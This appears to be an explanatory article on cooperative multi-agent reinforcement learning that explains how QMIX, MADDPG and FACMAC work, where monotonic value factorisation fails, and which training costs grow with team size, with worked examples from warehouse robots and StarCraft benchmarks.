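# Why QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC struggle with many agents, and what decentralized alternatives give up

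## What do agents learn, and what does it mean to centralize it?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, every agent acts, the environment changes, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. In the cooperative case, all agents receive the same reward and so form a team. QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC are well-known algorithms for training such teams. During training, each algorithm learns a function that scores the actions of all agents together.

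### A team of warehouse robots

We can introduce the vocabulary with a small simulated warehouse. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) presented a grid world in which robots find requested shelves, carry them to a workstation and return them. In the version that *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, each robot has five actions: stay, move forward, rotate left, rotate right, and toggle load, which picks up or sets down a shelf.

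The state is the complete description of the warehouse at one moment, including each robot's position and direction, where the shelves are, and which shelves have been requested. Each robot receives only an observation, which in the 2020 benchmark covers the 3×3 patch of grid around it. Another robot that has just left that patch may still be about to block the aisle, so remembering earlier observations is useful. A robot's history is the sequence of its own past observations and actions.

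Reward comes only with a completed delivery, so a robot has to get a long run of actions right before it receives any feedback. The simulator records a separate reward for each robot, and experimenters then combine these into one common reward, as *Coordination Matters* (2026) does. A robot that stood idle then receives the same reward as the robot that made the delivery.

A joint action lists the action each agent takes at one time step. Two robots with five actions each have 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions, four have 625, and ten have 9,765,625. In general, n robots have 5ⁿ joint actions.

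The standard model of such a task is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, builds it from these parts:

- a finite set of n agents;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states;
- a set of actions for each agent, whose combinations are the joint actions;
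- a transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′;
- a reward function R(s, **a**), which yields one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function for the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action;
- a horizon H, the number of steps in the task, or a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

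The task is cooperative because all agents share a single reward function, and decentralized because each agent receives its own observations and must choose its actions based only on its own history.

Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve exactly, even when they are tiny. Suppose two robots can each receive only two different observations, and the task lasts three steps. Each robot can then face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. A fixed rule assigns one of five actions to each history, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible rules per robot and about 6.1 billion pairs of rules. Finding the best pair is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. With a single agent that sees the full state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the task, so independent learners face it as much as a central planner does. Practical algorithms find good solutions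 instead of provably best ones.

### Policies, values and critics

An agent's policy is the rule it follows to choose actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action given the history. The team's joint policy is the collection of its agents' policies. If these are stochastic, each agent draws its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

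To improve a policy, most algorithms first estimate expected future reward. The state-value function V is the expected future reward from a situation under the current policies. The action-value function Q is the expected future reward after taking given actions in that situation and then following the current policies. "Situation" can mean the state, one agent's history or the histories of all agents, and many of the differences between algorithms come from this choice.

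V does not take actions as input. When two robots are about to enter the same cell from opposite sides, V gives one number, an average over the actions their policies might choose next. A joint Q gives separate values for both robots advancing and for one of them waiting. However, a table of Q would need 25 entries for each situation where a table of V needs one.

Agents can turn such estimates into behavior in two broad ways. Value-based methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, learn Q and then take the action with the highest value, so the policy is implicit in Q. Policy-gradient methods represent the policy explicitly, usually as a neural network, and adjust its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. Actor-critic methods are policy-gradient methods that also learn a value function. The policy is called the actor and the value function is called the critic, and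 the critic's estimates determine which actions the actor should take more often.

In the simplest version, which Amato sets out, the critic learns V, and the algorithm computes after every step

δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h),

where r is the reward just received, h the history before the action and h′ the history after it. Suppose a robot turns toward a requested shelf. There is no reward yet, but the critic's estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.5. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.475. The step went better than the critic had predicted, and the update makes that turn more probable in that situation. A negative δ would make it less probable. Once training ends the critic has no further use, since the actor alone chooses actions. That is why a critic may take in information that no robot will have on the warehouse floor.

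### Fresh data and old data

An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience produced by the current policies. After each round of updates, it discards its data and collects more. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the experience of earlier or different policies. It usually keeps a replay buffer, which stores past steps, each with the observations, the actions, the reward and what came next. Training samples from the buffer repeatedly, so the same step can contribute to many updates. When the buffer is full, new steps replace the oldest ones.

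QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC are off-policy and use replay buffers. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a single-agent actor-critic algorithm, is on-policy, as are its two team versions, IPPO (independent PPO) and MAPPO (multi-agent PPO). The distinction is slightly loose. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) points out that PPO reuses each batch of samples, correcting for changes in the policy since they were collected. But PPO keeps no buffer of samples from earlier in training.

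Old data can mislead an agent whose teammates are also learning. Suppose robot B gave way at a crossing early in training but no longer does. In the old records, robot A's "move forward" succeeds. Now the same action fails, even though A observes the same thing. From A's point of view, the environment has changed, a problem researchers call non-stationarity.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017), which introduced MADDPG, gives this as a main motivation for its design. The probability of the next state depends on B's policy when only A's action is given, but not when both robots' actions are given. A record of what happened when A advanced and B waited therefore stays valid even if B's policy later changes, and a critic that takes the joint action as input can safely learn from it. An independent learner treats its teammates as part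 of the environment, so its records can become outdated when their policies change. This problem is milder in on-policy training, because the data are never very old.

### Three things that "centralized" can describe

Much confusion about these algorithms comes from the word "centralized", which people apply to acting, to critics and to shared networks or data.

When acting is centralized, a central controller collects the histories of all agents and issues the joint action, which treats the team as one large agent. This needs fast and reliable communication for as long as the team operates. Amato notes that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, works this way, with one agent commanding every unit. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the same game, instead makes each unit a separate agent with its own limited view.

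"Centralized" can also describe the critic. A decentralized critic takes one agent's observation or history, whereas a centralized critic takes information about the whole team. Centralized critics differ in whether they take the joint action as input and in how they process it. A monolithic critic is a single network that takes the state and the whole joint action as one input. A factored critic computes a separate term for each agent, called a utility, from that agent's history and action, and a mixing network combines the utilities into one value for the team. Amato notes that a centralized critic estimates how well the current decentralized policies do, not what a central controller could achieve with the same information.

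"Centralized" can also describe what the agents share during training. With parameter sharing, all robots run copies of one network, often with a robot number as an extra input, and each robot's experience adjusts the same weights. After training, each robot carries its own copy and needs no contact with the others. Agents can also share data. A buffer that stores everyone's actions for the same time step requires something to gather them in one place.

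In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), algorithms train with team-wide information but let each agent act on its own observations. As far as Amato knows, nobody has formally defined the term. He applies it broadly, to any method that uses something in training that the agents won't have when they act, so he counts parameter sharing alone as CTDE.

| Method | Input to each policy when acting | Input to the value function in training | Shared networks and data |
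|---|---|---|---|
| Central controller | Histories of all agents | Histories of all agents, and the joint action if it learns Q | One learner, so everything |
| QMIX | Own history | Factored Q: own history and action for each utility, plus the state for the mixing network | Team replay buffer; a common utility network is optional |
| MADDPG | Own observation | Monolithic Q, one per agent: state or all observations, plus the joint action | Team replay buffer; separate networks |
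| FACMAC | Own history | Factored Q, one for the team: inputs as in QMIX | Team replay buffer; one actor network as published, though optional |
| MAPPO | Own observation or history | V: team-wide information, no actions | Fresh data; usually one actor and one critic for all |
| IPPO | Own observation or history | V: own observation or history, no actions | Fresh data; often one actor and one critic for all |

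Only the central controller needs the other agents' histories to act. QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC already act in a decentralized way. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) describes how QMIX's mixing network is removed once training has converged, and each agent selects its action from local information. MADDPG and FACMAC likewise keep their actors and drop their critics after training. Wanting robots that can work without a central computer is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer PPO to these three methods.

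MAPPO, often named as the simpler alternative, also trains centrally. Its critic takes in team-wide information but, unlike MADDPG's, not the joint action. IPPO provides a clearer contrast because each agent "simply estimates its local value function" (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*).

The name "IPPO" is used for setups with different degrees of independence. Yu and colleagues let all interchangeable agents share one policy network and one value network, in both IPPO and MAPPO, and Amato therefore classes IPPO with this sharing as CTDE. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), each agent has its own policy, value function and reward. Results for one version may not carry over to the other.

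### Two common complaints

People often say that QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC become intractable as the team grows, but the literature criticizes only some of these designs on this ground and presents others as the solution. The usual argument is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially, as 5ⁿ in the warehouse, so any function that scores joint actions must become unmanageable at the same rate. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the longer account of QMIX, makes a version of this argument. It says that training a fully centralized critic becomes impractical beyond "a handful of agents", and offers QMIX as a way around the problem. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), which applies QMIX to teams of language models, repeats both the exponential count and the solution. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020)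 makes a similar criticism of MADDPG's monolithic critic. "Intractable" is also vague, since it could refer to the search for the best joint action, the size of a network's input, the number of networks, or the amount of experience needed for learning.

The other complaint is that the three algorithms yield deterministic policies and therefore cannot play mixed strategies, which randomize between actions as a good rock-paper-scissors player does to stay unpredictable. A trained QMIX agent takes whichever action has the highest utility, MADDPG learns deterministic policies by design, and FACMAC builds on the same kind of policy gradient as MADDPG. PPO, by contrast, keeps explicit probabilities over actions. In the warehouse, the worry would be that two robots with the same fixed rule and mirror-image histories meet head-on in a narrow aisle. Both would keep waiting or both would keep pushing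 forward, whereas random choices would eventually let one through.

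## How do QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC work?

Both complaints concern what these algorithms compute during training, which differs among the three, though they share a basic cycle. The agents act, with some added randomness so that they try new actions. The algorithm then draws a batch of past steps from the replay buffer, measures how far off its value estimates are, and adjusts its networks slightly.

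All three algorithms measure the error in the same way. For a stored step, the algorithm has an estimate Q of the value of the joint action that the team took. It also has the reward r that followed, and it can estimate the value of the next situation. Together these give a target,

y = r + γ × (estimated value of the next situation),

and the loss is the squared difference (y − Q)². The target contains one real reward that Q only predicted, so moving Q toward y tends to improve it. Researchers call y − Q the temporal-difference error. It is the counterpart for Q of the δ that a simple actor-critic method computes with V. To estimate the next value, the algorithms use a target network, a delayed copy of the network in training. Without the delay, every update to Q would also move the target.

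### QMIX mixes one utility per agent

QMIX combines three kinds of network. Each agent has a utility network that takes the agent's latest observation and its previous action. This network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory from step to step, which stands in for the agent's history. It outputs one utility for each available action, which means five numbers for a warehouse robot. Only the combination of all the agents' utilities estimates a reward.

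The mixing network computes that combination. It takes one utility from each agent, the one for the action the agent took, and outputs the team value Q_tot. With a single hidden layer, the calculation is

Q_tot = **w**₂ · ELU(**W**₁**q** + **b**₁) + b₂,

where **q** is the list of utilities, **W**₁ and **w**₂ are weights, **b**₁ and b₂ are biases, and ELU is a smooth function that rises with its input. The biases may have either sign, but the weights may not be negative.

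The mixing network's weights and biases come from hypernetworks, which are networks that output another network's parameters, in this case from the full state. An absolute value at the end keeps the weights non-negative. Because the weights depend on the state, a robot's utility can count heavily when it is carrying a requested shelf and barely at all when it is idle. Rashid and colleagues explain in their longer account of QMIX that feeding the state directly into the mixing network would be too restrictive, because the non-negative weights would make Q_tot rise with every number in the state description, even a robot's x-coordinate.

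For each stored step, QMIX computes the loss

(y − Q_tot(**h**, **a**, s))², with y = r + γ max Q_tot(**h**′, **a**′, s′),

where **h** lists the agents' histories, the primes mark the next step, and the maximum runs over all next joint actions **a**′. One gradient step on this loss adjusts the utility networks and the hypernetworks together.

For example, a stored step might have robot A moving forward and robot B waiting, with utilities of 1.2 and 0.5 for those actions. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the hidden layer and assume the hypernetworks produce weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and a bias of 0.1. Then Q_tot = 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.26. Neither robot made a delivery, so r = 0. In the next state, the robots' highest utilities are 1.5 and 1.0, the weights are 0.8 and 0.5, and the bias is again 0.1. The best next Q_tot is therefore 1.8, and with γ = 0.99 the target y is 1.782.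 The estimate was too low by 0.522, so the update raises both utilities. The gradient for A's utility is twice as large as the gradient for B's, because A's weight is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, so the single team reward gives each agent a different training signal.

The maximum in y looks like the expensive part, since ten robots have almost ten million joint actions. The non-negative weights remove the need for a search. Start from any joint action and replace robot A's action with the one that has A's highest utility. Q_tot cannot fall, because A's utility reaches the output only through non-negative weights and a rising function. Now do the same for robot B, and so on. After one replacement per robot, every robot is taking its own highest-utility action, and no joint action has a higher Q_tot. Formally, the condition is

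∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i,

where Qᵢ is agent i's utility. Researchers call this property monotonicity. Because of it, QMIX needs to compare only five utilities per robot, and the time for the maximization grows linearly with the number of agents.

Because of the same property, the actions that the trained robots choose separately form the joint action that maximizes Q_tot. However, Q_tot is a learned function and may be wrong.

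### What a monotonic mix cannot represent

In QMIX, each action has a single utility, so an agent ranks its own actions the same way whatever its teammates do at that moment. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) acknowledged when they introduced the algorithm in *QMIX* that it cannot exactly represent a value function in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

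Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested this with a one-step game for two agents. Each agent chooses A, B or C, and both receive the reward in the corresponding cell:

| Agent 1 ↓, agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1's best choice is A if agent 2 also plays A, but A is its worst choice if agent 2 plays B or C, so no single ranking of agent 1's actions fits both cases. A warehouse would have the same structure if some shelves needed two robots to lift them and toppled when one robot tried alone.

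Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this game for 20,000 steps while both agents acted completely at random. All nine joint actions came up often, so a lack of exploration could not explain a failure. QMIX learned these values:

| Agent 1 ↓, agent 2 → | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8.08 | −8.08 | −8.08 |
| B | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | −8.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Agent 1's highest utility was for B and agent 2's was for C, so the trained agents would receive 0 instead of 8. Once both agents rank A last, monotonicity prevents (A, A) from scoring higher than the other joint actions that contain A. The best fit gives all five the same value, and the average of one 8 and four −12s is −8, which explains the value near −8.

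A better monotonic fit exists, though. If both agents rank A first, the mix can assign 8 to (A, A) and −6 to the other eight joint actions, since −6 is the average of four −12s and four 0s. The total squared error is then 288, compared with 320 for the −8 solution, and the agents would choose (A, A). Monotonicity rules out an exact fit in this game, but it does not by itself explain the wrong choice, since training also settled on the worse of these two approximations.

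If we lower the 8 to a 6, monotonicity alone is enough to cause the failure. Ranking A last now gives a squared error of 259.2, while ranking A first still gives 288, so even the best monotonic least-squares fit would make the agents choose a worse joint action.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute this kind of failure to the loss weighting every joint action equally. A fit can have a lower total error if it is accurate for several poor joint actions and wrong about the one good one. Their example is the original matrix with the 8. The monotonic fit they print for it, with −12 for every joint action that includes A, has a squared error of 400, so it is not the best fit, but the version with the 6 shows that their general point holds. They also note that ordinary training does not weight joint actions equally. The replay buffer contains each joint action as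 often as the agents took it, so the outcome also depends on how the agents explore.

QMIX can still work in some games that break the monotonicity condition. Rashid and colleagues give a two-action game with payoffs of 2 for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 when the agents differ. An agent's best action depends on its partner's here too, but QMIX learns to choose (B, B) and estimates its value correctly. The risk of failure is greatest when failed coordination carries a large penalty.

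Larger tasks can have this structure too. Son and colleagues built a grid world in which predators receive a reward of 1 when at least two of them catch a prey together and a penalty when one catches it alone. With four predators and a penalty of 1.0 or 1.5, QMIX's agents learned to run away from the prey. Running away brings no reward, but it is safer for a predator whose ranking of actions can't depend on whether a partner is about to join in.

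Partial observability adds another limit. Suppose robot A should move forward when the aisle is clear, but not when another robot is waiting behind a shelf. If A's history is the same in both cases, its utilities are also the same. The mixing network receives the full state, but it cannot reverse A's ranking of its actions.

### MADDPG gives every agent its own actor and critic

QMIX chooses actions by comparing utilities, which works when there are only a few actions, but a wheel speed or steering angle can take infinitely many values. Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG for such continuous actions. It extends deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a single-agent method, to several agents.

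Each agent i has two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor μᵢ takes the agent's own observation oᵢ and deterministically outputs one action. The critic Qᵢ takes all agents' actions and observations, or the full state if available in place of the observations, and outputs a single number. The critic is monolithic, with no separate utilities or monotonicity constraint. In the original experiments, the actors had two layers of 64 units and no memory of earlier observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes actors that use histories instead, which suits partially observable tasks better.

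During training, the agents add random noise to their actors' outputs in order to explore. The critic's loss for a stored step is

(y − Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ))², with y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′).

Here x is the team-wide information, a₁ to aₙ are the actions the agents took, and rᵢ is agent i's reward. Qᵢ′ is the target critic, and the next actions a₁′ to aₙ′ are the outputs of delayed copies of all the actors. MADDPG's target contains no maximum because it uses the joint action these actors produce, whereas QMIX searches for the best next joint action.

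The actor's update depends on a slope. Since the actions are continuous, the algorithm can calculate how the critic's output would change if agent i's action changed slightly. It then moves the actor's parameters θᵢ so that the action shifts in the direction that raises the value:

∇J = average of ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) × ∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ)/∂aᵢ, evaluated at aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ).

The first factor describes how the parameters affect the action, and the second describes how the action affects the value. Say robot A's actor outputs a speed of 0.6 and the critic's slope at that speed is +0.3. The slope is positive, so the update makes A a little faster in that situation. If the slope were negative, the update would slow A down.

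In this formula, agent i's action comes from its current actor, but the other agents' actions come from the replay buffer. The critic can safely learn from old joint actions, but they can push the actor in the wrong direction. The actor's update adapts agent i to what its teammates did when the step was stored, which may be quite unlike what they do now.

MADDPG uses separate critics because it is meant for competition as well as cooperation, and competing agents have different rewards. In a team with one shared reward, the critics all estimate the same quantity, so Amato presents the cooperative version with a single critic. Computing the critics' targets requires access to every agent's policy during training, but Lowe and colleagues showed that an agent can instead learn approximate models of the other agents' policies from their actions. In a two-agent task where a speaker has to tell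 a listener which landmark to approach, training with these models reached the same success rate as training with the true policies.

### FACMAC combines actors with a factored critic

FACMAC combines MADDPG-style actors with a critic structured like QMIX's. Each actor maps its agent's own history to an action.

The team has one critic instead of one per agent, with a mixing network and hypernetworks as in QMIX. The utility network differs from QMIX's, because it takes the action as an input and outputs a single utility. In the published experiments it took only the current observation and the action, without a memory. The loss has the same form as QMIX's, but the target is

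y = r + γ Q_tot(**h**′, μ₁(h₁′), …, μₙ(hₙ′), s′),

where delayed copies of the actors supply the next actions and delayed copies of the critic's networks supply their value.

This target explains why FACMAC can do without monotonicity. QMIX needs monotonicity to find the maximum in its target and to let each agent choose an action alone. In FACMAC, the actors choose the actions in both cases. The agents' individual highest-utility actions therefore don't have to form the best joint action together, and the mixing weights may be negative. Peng and colleagues keep the monotonic mix as their standard version and call the other version FACMAC-nonmonotonic. The two are easy to confuse because the paper presents freedom from the constraint as an advantage of FACMAC in general.

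The update to the actors also differs from MADDPG's. FACMAC inserts every agent's current action into the critic:

∇J = average of ∇**μ** × ∂Q_tot(**h**, μ₁(h₁), …, μₙ(hₙ), s)/∂**μ**,

where **μ** is the list of all the actors' outputs. The stored step supplies the histories and the state, but none of the actions. Peng and colleagues call this the centralized policy gradient.

### The continuous matrix game

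Peng and colleagues built a game to isolate the effect of the new gradient. Two agents each choose one continuous number. The reward rises gradually along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Everywhere else, the agents receive a small punishment that grows with distance from the origin. The agents have to advance together, because if one moves ahead alone, they leave the path.

| Method | Critic | Teammates' actions in the actor update | Result |
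|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Monolithic | From the buffer | Stalls at a local optimum |
| MADDPG with the centralized gradient | Monolithic | From current policies | Reaches the optimum |
| FACMAC | Factored, monotonic | From current policies | Stalls |
| FACMAC-nonmonotonic | Factored, unconstrained | From current policies | Reaches the optimum |

The first two rows differ only in the gradient, so comparing them isolates its effect. In the third row, which is less often discussed, standard FACMAC fails despite its better gradient. Agent 1's best number depends on agent 2's, which violates monotonicity, so FACMAC's critic cannot represent the path. MADDPG's critic can represent it, but its actors receive misleading slopes. Success in this game required both a critic that can represent the path and slopes that reflect the current policies.

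Peng and colleagues say MADDPG fails because each agent improves its own action while the others' actions stay fixed, and because those fixed actions are out of date. They describe FACMAC's gradient as optimizing over the whole joint action space instead. But for a differentiable critic, the gradient over the joint action is just the list of slopes in each agent's own action. If both methods evaluated those slopes at the same joint action, they would produce the same update, so the real difference is where the teammates' actions come from.

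A simple function with a ridge shows how much this can matter:

Q(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + a₂ − 10(a₁ − a₂)².

An example value function rewards two agents for moving forward and penalizes them for drifting apart. Its slope with respect to agent 1's action is 1 − 20(a₁ − a₂). When both policies currently output 0.5, each agent's slope is 1, so the centralized gradient moves both forward together. But if the buffer still contains old steps in which agent 2 chose 0.1, using that stored action makes agent 1's slope 1 − 20 × 0.4 = −7, and the update pulls agent 1 back. Over many stored steps, agent 1 settles only 0.05 ahead of agent 2's average action in the buffer.

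Researchers call this tendency relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions to one that does best with the right partner action. Using all agents' current actions to compute the gradient reduces the problem but does not remove every local optimum. If the slope of the estimated value with respect to each agent's action is zero at the current joint action, the centralized gradient is also zero, even if a large change by several agents at once would help.

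Peng and colleagues point out that the two gradients are the same when the mixing network only adds the utilities. Each agent's slope then depends on its own utility and not on its teammates' actions. This critic gives no misleading slopes, but it also doesn't capture how the agents' actions interact.

The same researchers then tested the methods on a task closer to Son and colleagues' predator game, with three predators and continuous movement. The team earned 10 if one predator touched the prey while another was close by, and lost 1 if a predator touched it alone. MADDPG and standard FACMAC failed to learn anything useful, while FACMAC-nonmonotonic learned to capture the prey.

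### How the gradient reaches discrete actions

MADDPG and FACMAC update their actors by changing actions slightly. A warehouse robot has only five separate actions, so no action is only slightly different from "rotate left". If the actor outputs probabilities and the algorithm draws an action from them, the draw breaks the chain of derivatives between the critic and the actor. The Gumbel-Softmax method approximates the missing derivatives. Lowe and colleagues used it for agents that send discrete messages, and Peng and colleagues used it for all actions in StarCraft.

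The method first moves the randomness outside the network, so that the choice of action is a fixed function of scores and random noise. The actor outputs a score zₖ for each action k. The algorithm then draws an independent random number gₖ for each action from the Gumbel distribution and picks the action with the highest zₖ + gₖ. This selects each action with the same probability that a softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, would assign to it.

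Picking the highest entry is still an abrupt operation, so the second step replaces it with a smooth version:

xₖ = exp((zₖ + gₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + gⱼ)/T).

The numbers xₖ are positive and add up to 1. At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one action, but the gradients become erratic. Raising T makes the gradients smoother but spreads the weight over more actions.

Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The sums are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, so the robot takes the second action even though the first had the highest score. At T = 1 the smooth version is about (0.38, 0.56, 0.06). A robot cannot carry out 38% of one action and 56% of another, so Peng and colleagues use the straight-through variant, in which the critic receives the definite choice (0, 1, 0) and the backward calculation uses the slopes of the smooth version. If the critic's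 slopes favor the second action, the update raises that action's score.

This approximation is workable, but its slopes are calculated at a blend of actions that no agent took. The critic also has to estimate sensible slopes between discrete actions, although its training data contain only discrete actions. QMIX avoids both problems because it only compares the utilities of the available actions.

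### What factoring buys and what it gives up

QMIX's factored form is useful mainly because each agent can find its part of the best joint action alone. This requires the joint action with the highest team value to consist of each agent's highest-utility action, a condition Son and colleagues named Individual-Global-Max (IGM). Monotonicity guarantees IGM but is stricter than necessary, because it also restricts the values of all the other joint actions. In the 3-by-3 game, giving A the highest utility for each agent would be enough to satisfy IGM.

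Several methods occupy different points between a simple sum and an unrestricted joint function.

| Method | Form of the joint action-value function | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| VDN (value decomposition networks) | Sum of the utilities | Only separate contributions from each agent |
| QMIX | Monotonic mix of the utilities | Values for which no agent's ranking of its actions depends on its teammates' actions |
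| Weighted QMIX | Monotonic mix to choose actions, plus an unrestricted Q to compute targets | Any values in the second Q; the mix keeps QMIX's limits but gives good joint actions more weight |
| QTRAN | Sum to choose actions, plus an unrestricted Q that extra loss terms tie to it | More than VDN can |
| QPLEX | Best value minus a shortfall that may depend on the whole joint action | In principle, every function that satisfies IGM |
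| FACMAC-nonmonotonic | Unconstrained mix of the utilities | Values that break monotonicity, since no maximization depends on the mix |
| MADDPG | No utilities | No restriction from the form of the critic |

QMIX outperforms VDN even in a small two-step game by Rashid and colleagues. Agent 1's first action determines which of two games the pair plays next. In the first, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the second, the reward is 0 for (A, A), 8 for (B, B) and 1 when the agents differ. VDN's sum of per-agent values cannot fit the second game, because an agent's switch from A to B adds 1 or 7 depending on its partner's action. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for the best joint action there, so it chose the first game and its certain 7. QMIX learned 8.00 and chose the second game. An error in representing one step can therefore cause a wrong choice at an earlier step, because the earlier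 step's target includes the faulty value.

A method may represent fewer functions in practice than it can in theory. QTRAN solved the 3-by-3 game, and Son and colleagues present it as able to factor any task that satisfies IGM. Amato disagrees, saying the proofs show that QTRAN's solutions satisfy IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every function that does. QPLEX is proven to represent every such function, but common implementations compute its weights from the state instead of the joint history, and according to Amato they lose the full range in partially observable tasks.

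More freedom can also make learning harder. QTRAN's extra loss terms are difficult to optimize, and Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN did poorly in StarCraft battles. FACMAC-nonmonotonic solved the games that standard FACMAC could not, but did significantly worse than standard FACMAC on the harder StarCraft maps. A monotonic mix rules out some correct value functions but also many wrong ones, which can help when the task doesn't require the correct ones it excludes.

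## Which costs grow as agents are added?

QMIX, MADDPG and FACMAC treat the joint action differently, so adding agents does not affect their training equally. A larger team can increase the demands of training in four ways. There are more joint actions to list or search. The networks take in more numbers, so they need more parameters and arithmetic. More data has to be stored in the replay buffer and fetched from it. The agents may also need more experience before they learn to act well together. An algorithm can avoid one of these problems completely and still be severely affected by another.

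### A battle with 27 agents

The SMAC map 27m_vs_30m is a useful test case because it has the largest team in the benchmark. Twenty-seven marines, each a separate agent, fight 30 controlled by the game's built-in AI. For this map, *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 36 actions per agent, 285 features in each observation and 1,170 features in the state.

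All three numbers depend on how many units are on the map. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that SMAC gives every agent six basic actions (four moves, "stop", and a "no-op" for dead units) and one attack action per enemy. With 30 enemies, each agent therefore has 36 actions. An observation has five numbers, such as distance and health, for each of the 30 enemies and 26 teammates. It also has four numbers for where the agent can move and one for its own health, for a total of 56 × 5 + 5 = 285.

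The state has four numbers for each of the 27 agents, three for each of the 30 enemies, and the last action of every agent. Each last action is encoded as 36 numbers, one 1 and 35 zeros. The total is 27 × 4 + 30 × 3 + 27 × 36 = 1,170 numbers, and 83% of them encode the agents' last actions.

### Searching the joint actions

With 36 actions for each of 27 agents, there are 36²⁷ joint actions, or about 10⁴². This is an upper bound because, as Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) explain in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, agents can attack only enemies within shooting range and dead units can only take the no-op. But even if every marine could only stop or move in one of four directions, there would still be about 7 × 10¹⁸ joint actions.

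A naive joint-action learner applies ordinary Q-learning to the team as if it were one agent. Q-learning networks usually have one output per action, so this one would need 10⁴² outputs. It could instead take the joint action as an input of 27 × 36 = 972 numbers and output a single value. Such a network can score any one joint action with little computation, but the Q-learning target contains a maximum over all next joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. Unless something is known about the function's structure, the only sure way to find the maximum is to score every joint action. At a billion scores per second, this would take about 3 × 10²⁵ years for a single stored step.

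MADDPG and FACMAC never perform this search over joint actions because their actors supply the next joint action. For n agents with m actions each, QMIX's monotonic mixing makes it possible to compare n × m utilities (972 on this map) instead of mⁿ joint values.

An intermediate design, the coordination graph, connects some of the agents and gives a value to each combination of actions by a connected pair. If every pair of the 27 marines were connected, there would be 351 pairs with 1,296 combinations each, or about 455,000 values. These are easy to store, but finding the joint action with the highest total can still be slow, depending on which agents the graph connects. Rashid and colleagues describe QMIX as the extreme case of a graph with no connections, so each agent can search its own actions separately.

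The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, but computation grows exponentially only for algorithms that have to go through them all. Rashid and colleagues criticize MADDPG for a different reason, saying it scales poorly because its critics' input grows.

### Larger networks

Each MADDPG critic takes the observations and actions of all agents. If an observation has o numbers and an action has a numbers, the input has n(o + a) numbers. On 27m_vs_30m, that is 27 × (285 + 36) = 8,667. There are also n critics, one for each agent. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, derive a total critic cost per update proportional to

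n × b × [n(o + a)h + lh²],

where b is the number of stored steps in a batch, h the number of units in each hidden layer, and l the number of layers. The first term in the brackets is the work of the first layer, which has to process the whole input. The second is the work of the later layers, which does not depend on the size of the team. Multiplying out gives n² in the first term, so the cost is quadratic in the number of agents.

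With 64 units per layer, each critic's first layer has 8,667 × 64 = 554,688 weights and the next has only 4,096. In a small task with three agents and 20 numbers per agent, the first layer needs only 3,840 weights, slightly fewer than the second. The quadratic term is therefore small at first and dominates as the team grows. Jensen and Goppelsroeder compared MADDPG's running time with that of a version whose critics see only the nearest few agents, and the gap widened beyond 45 agents.

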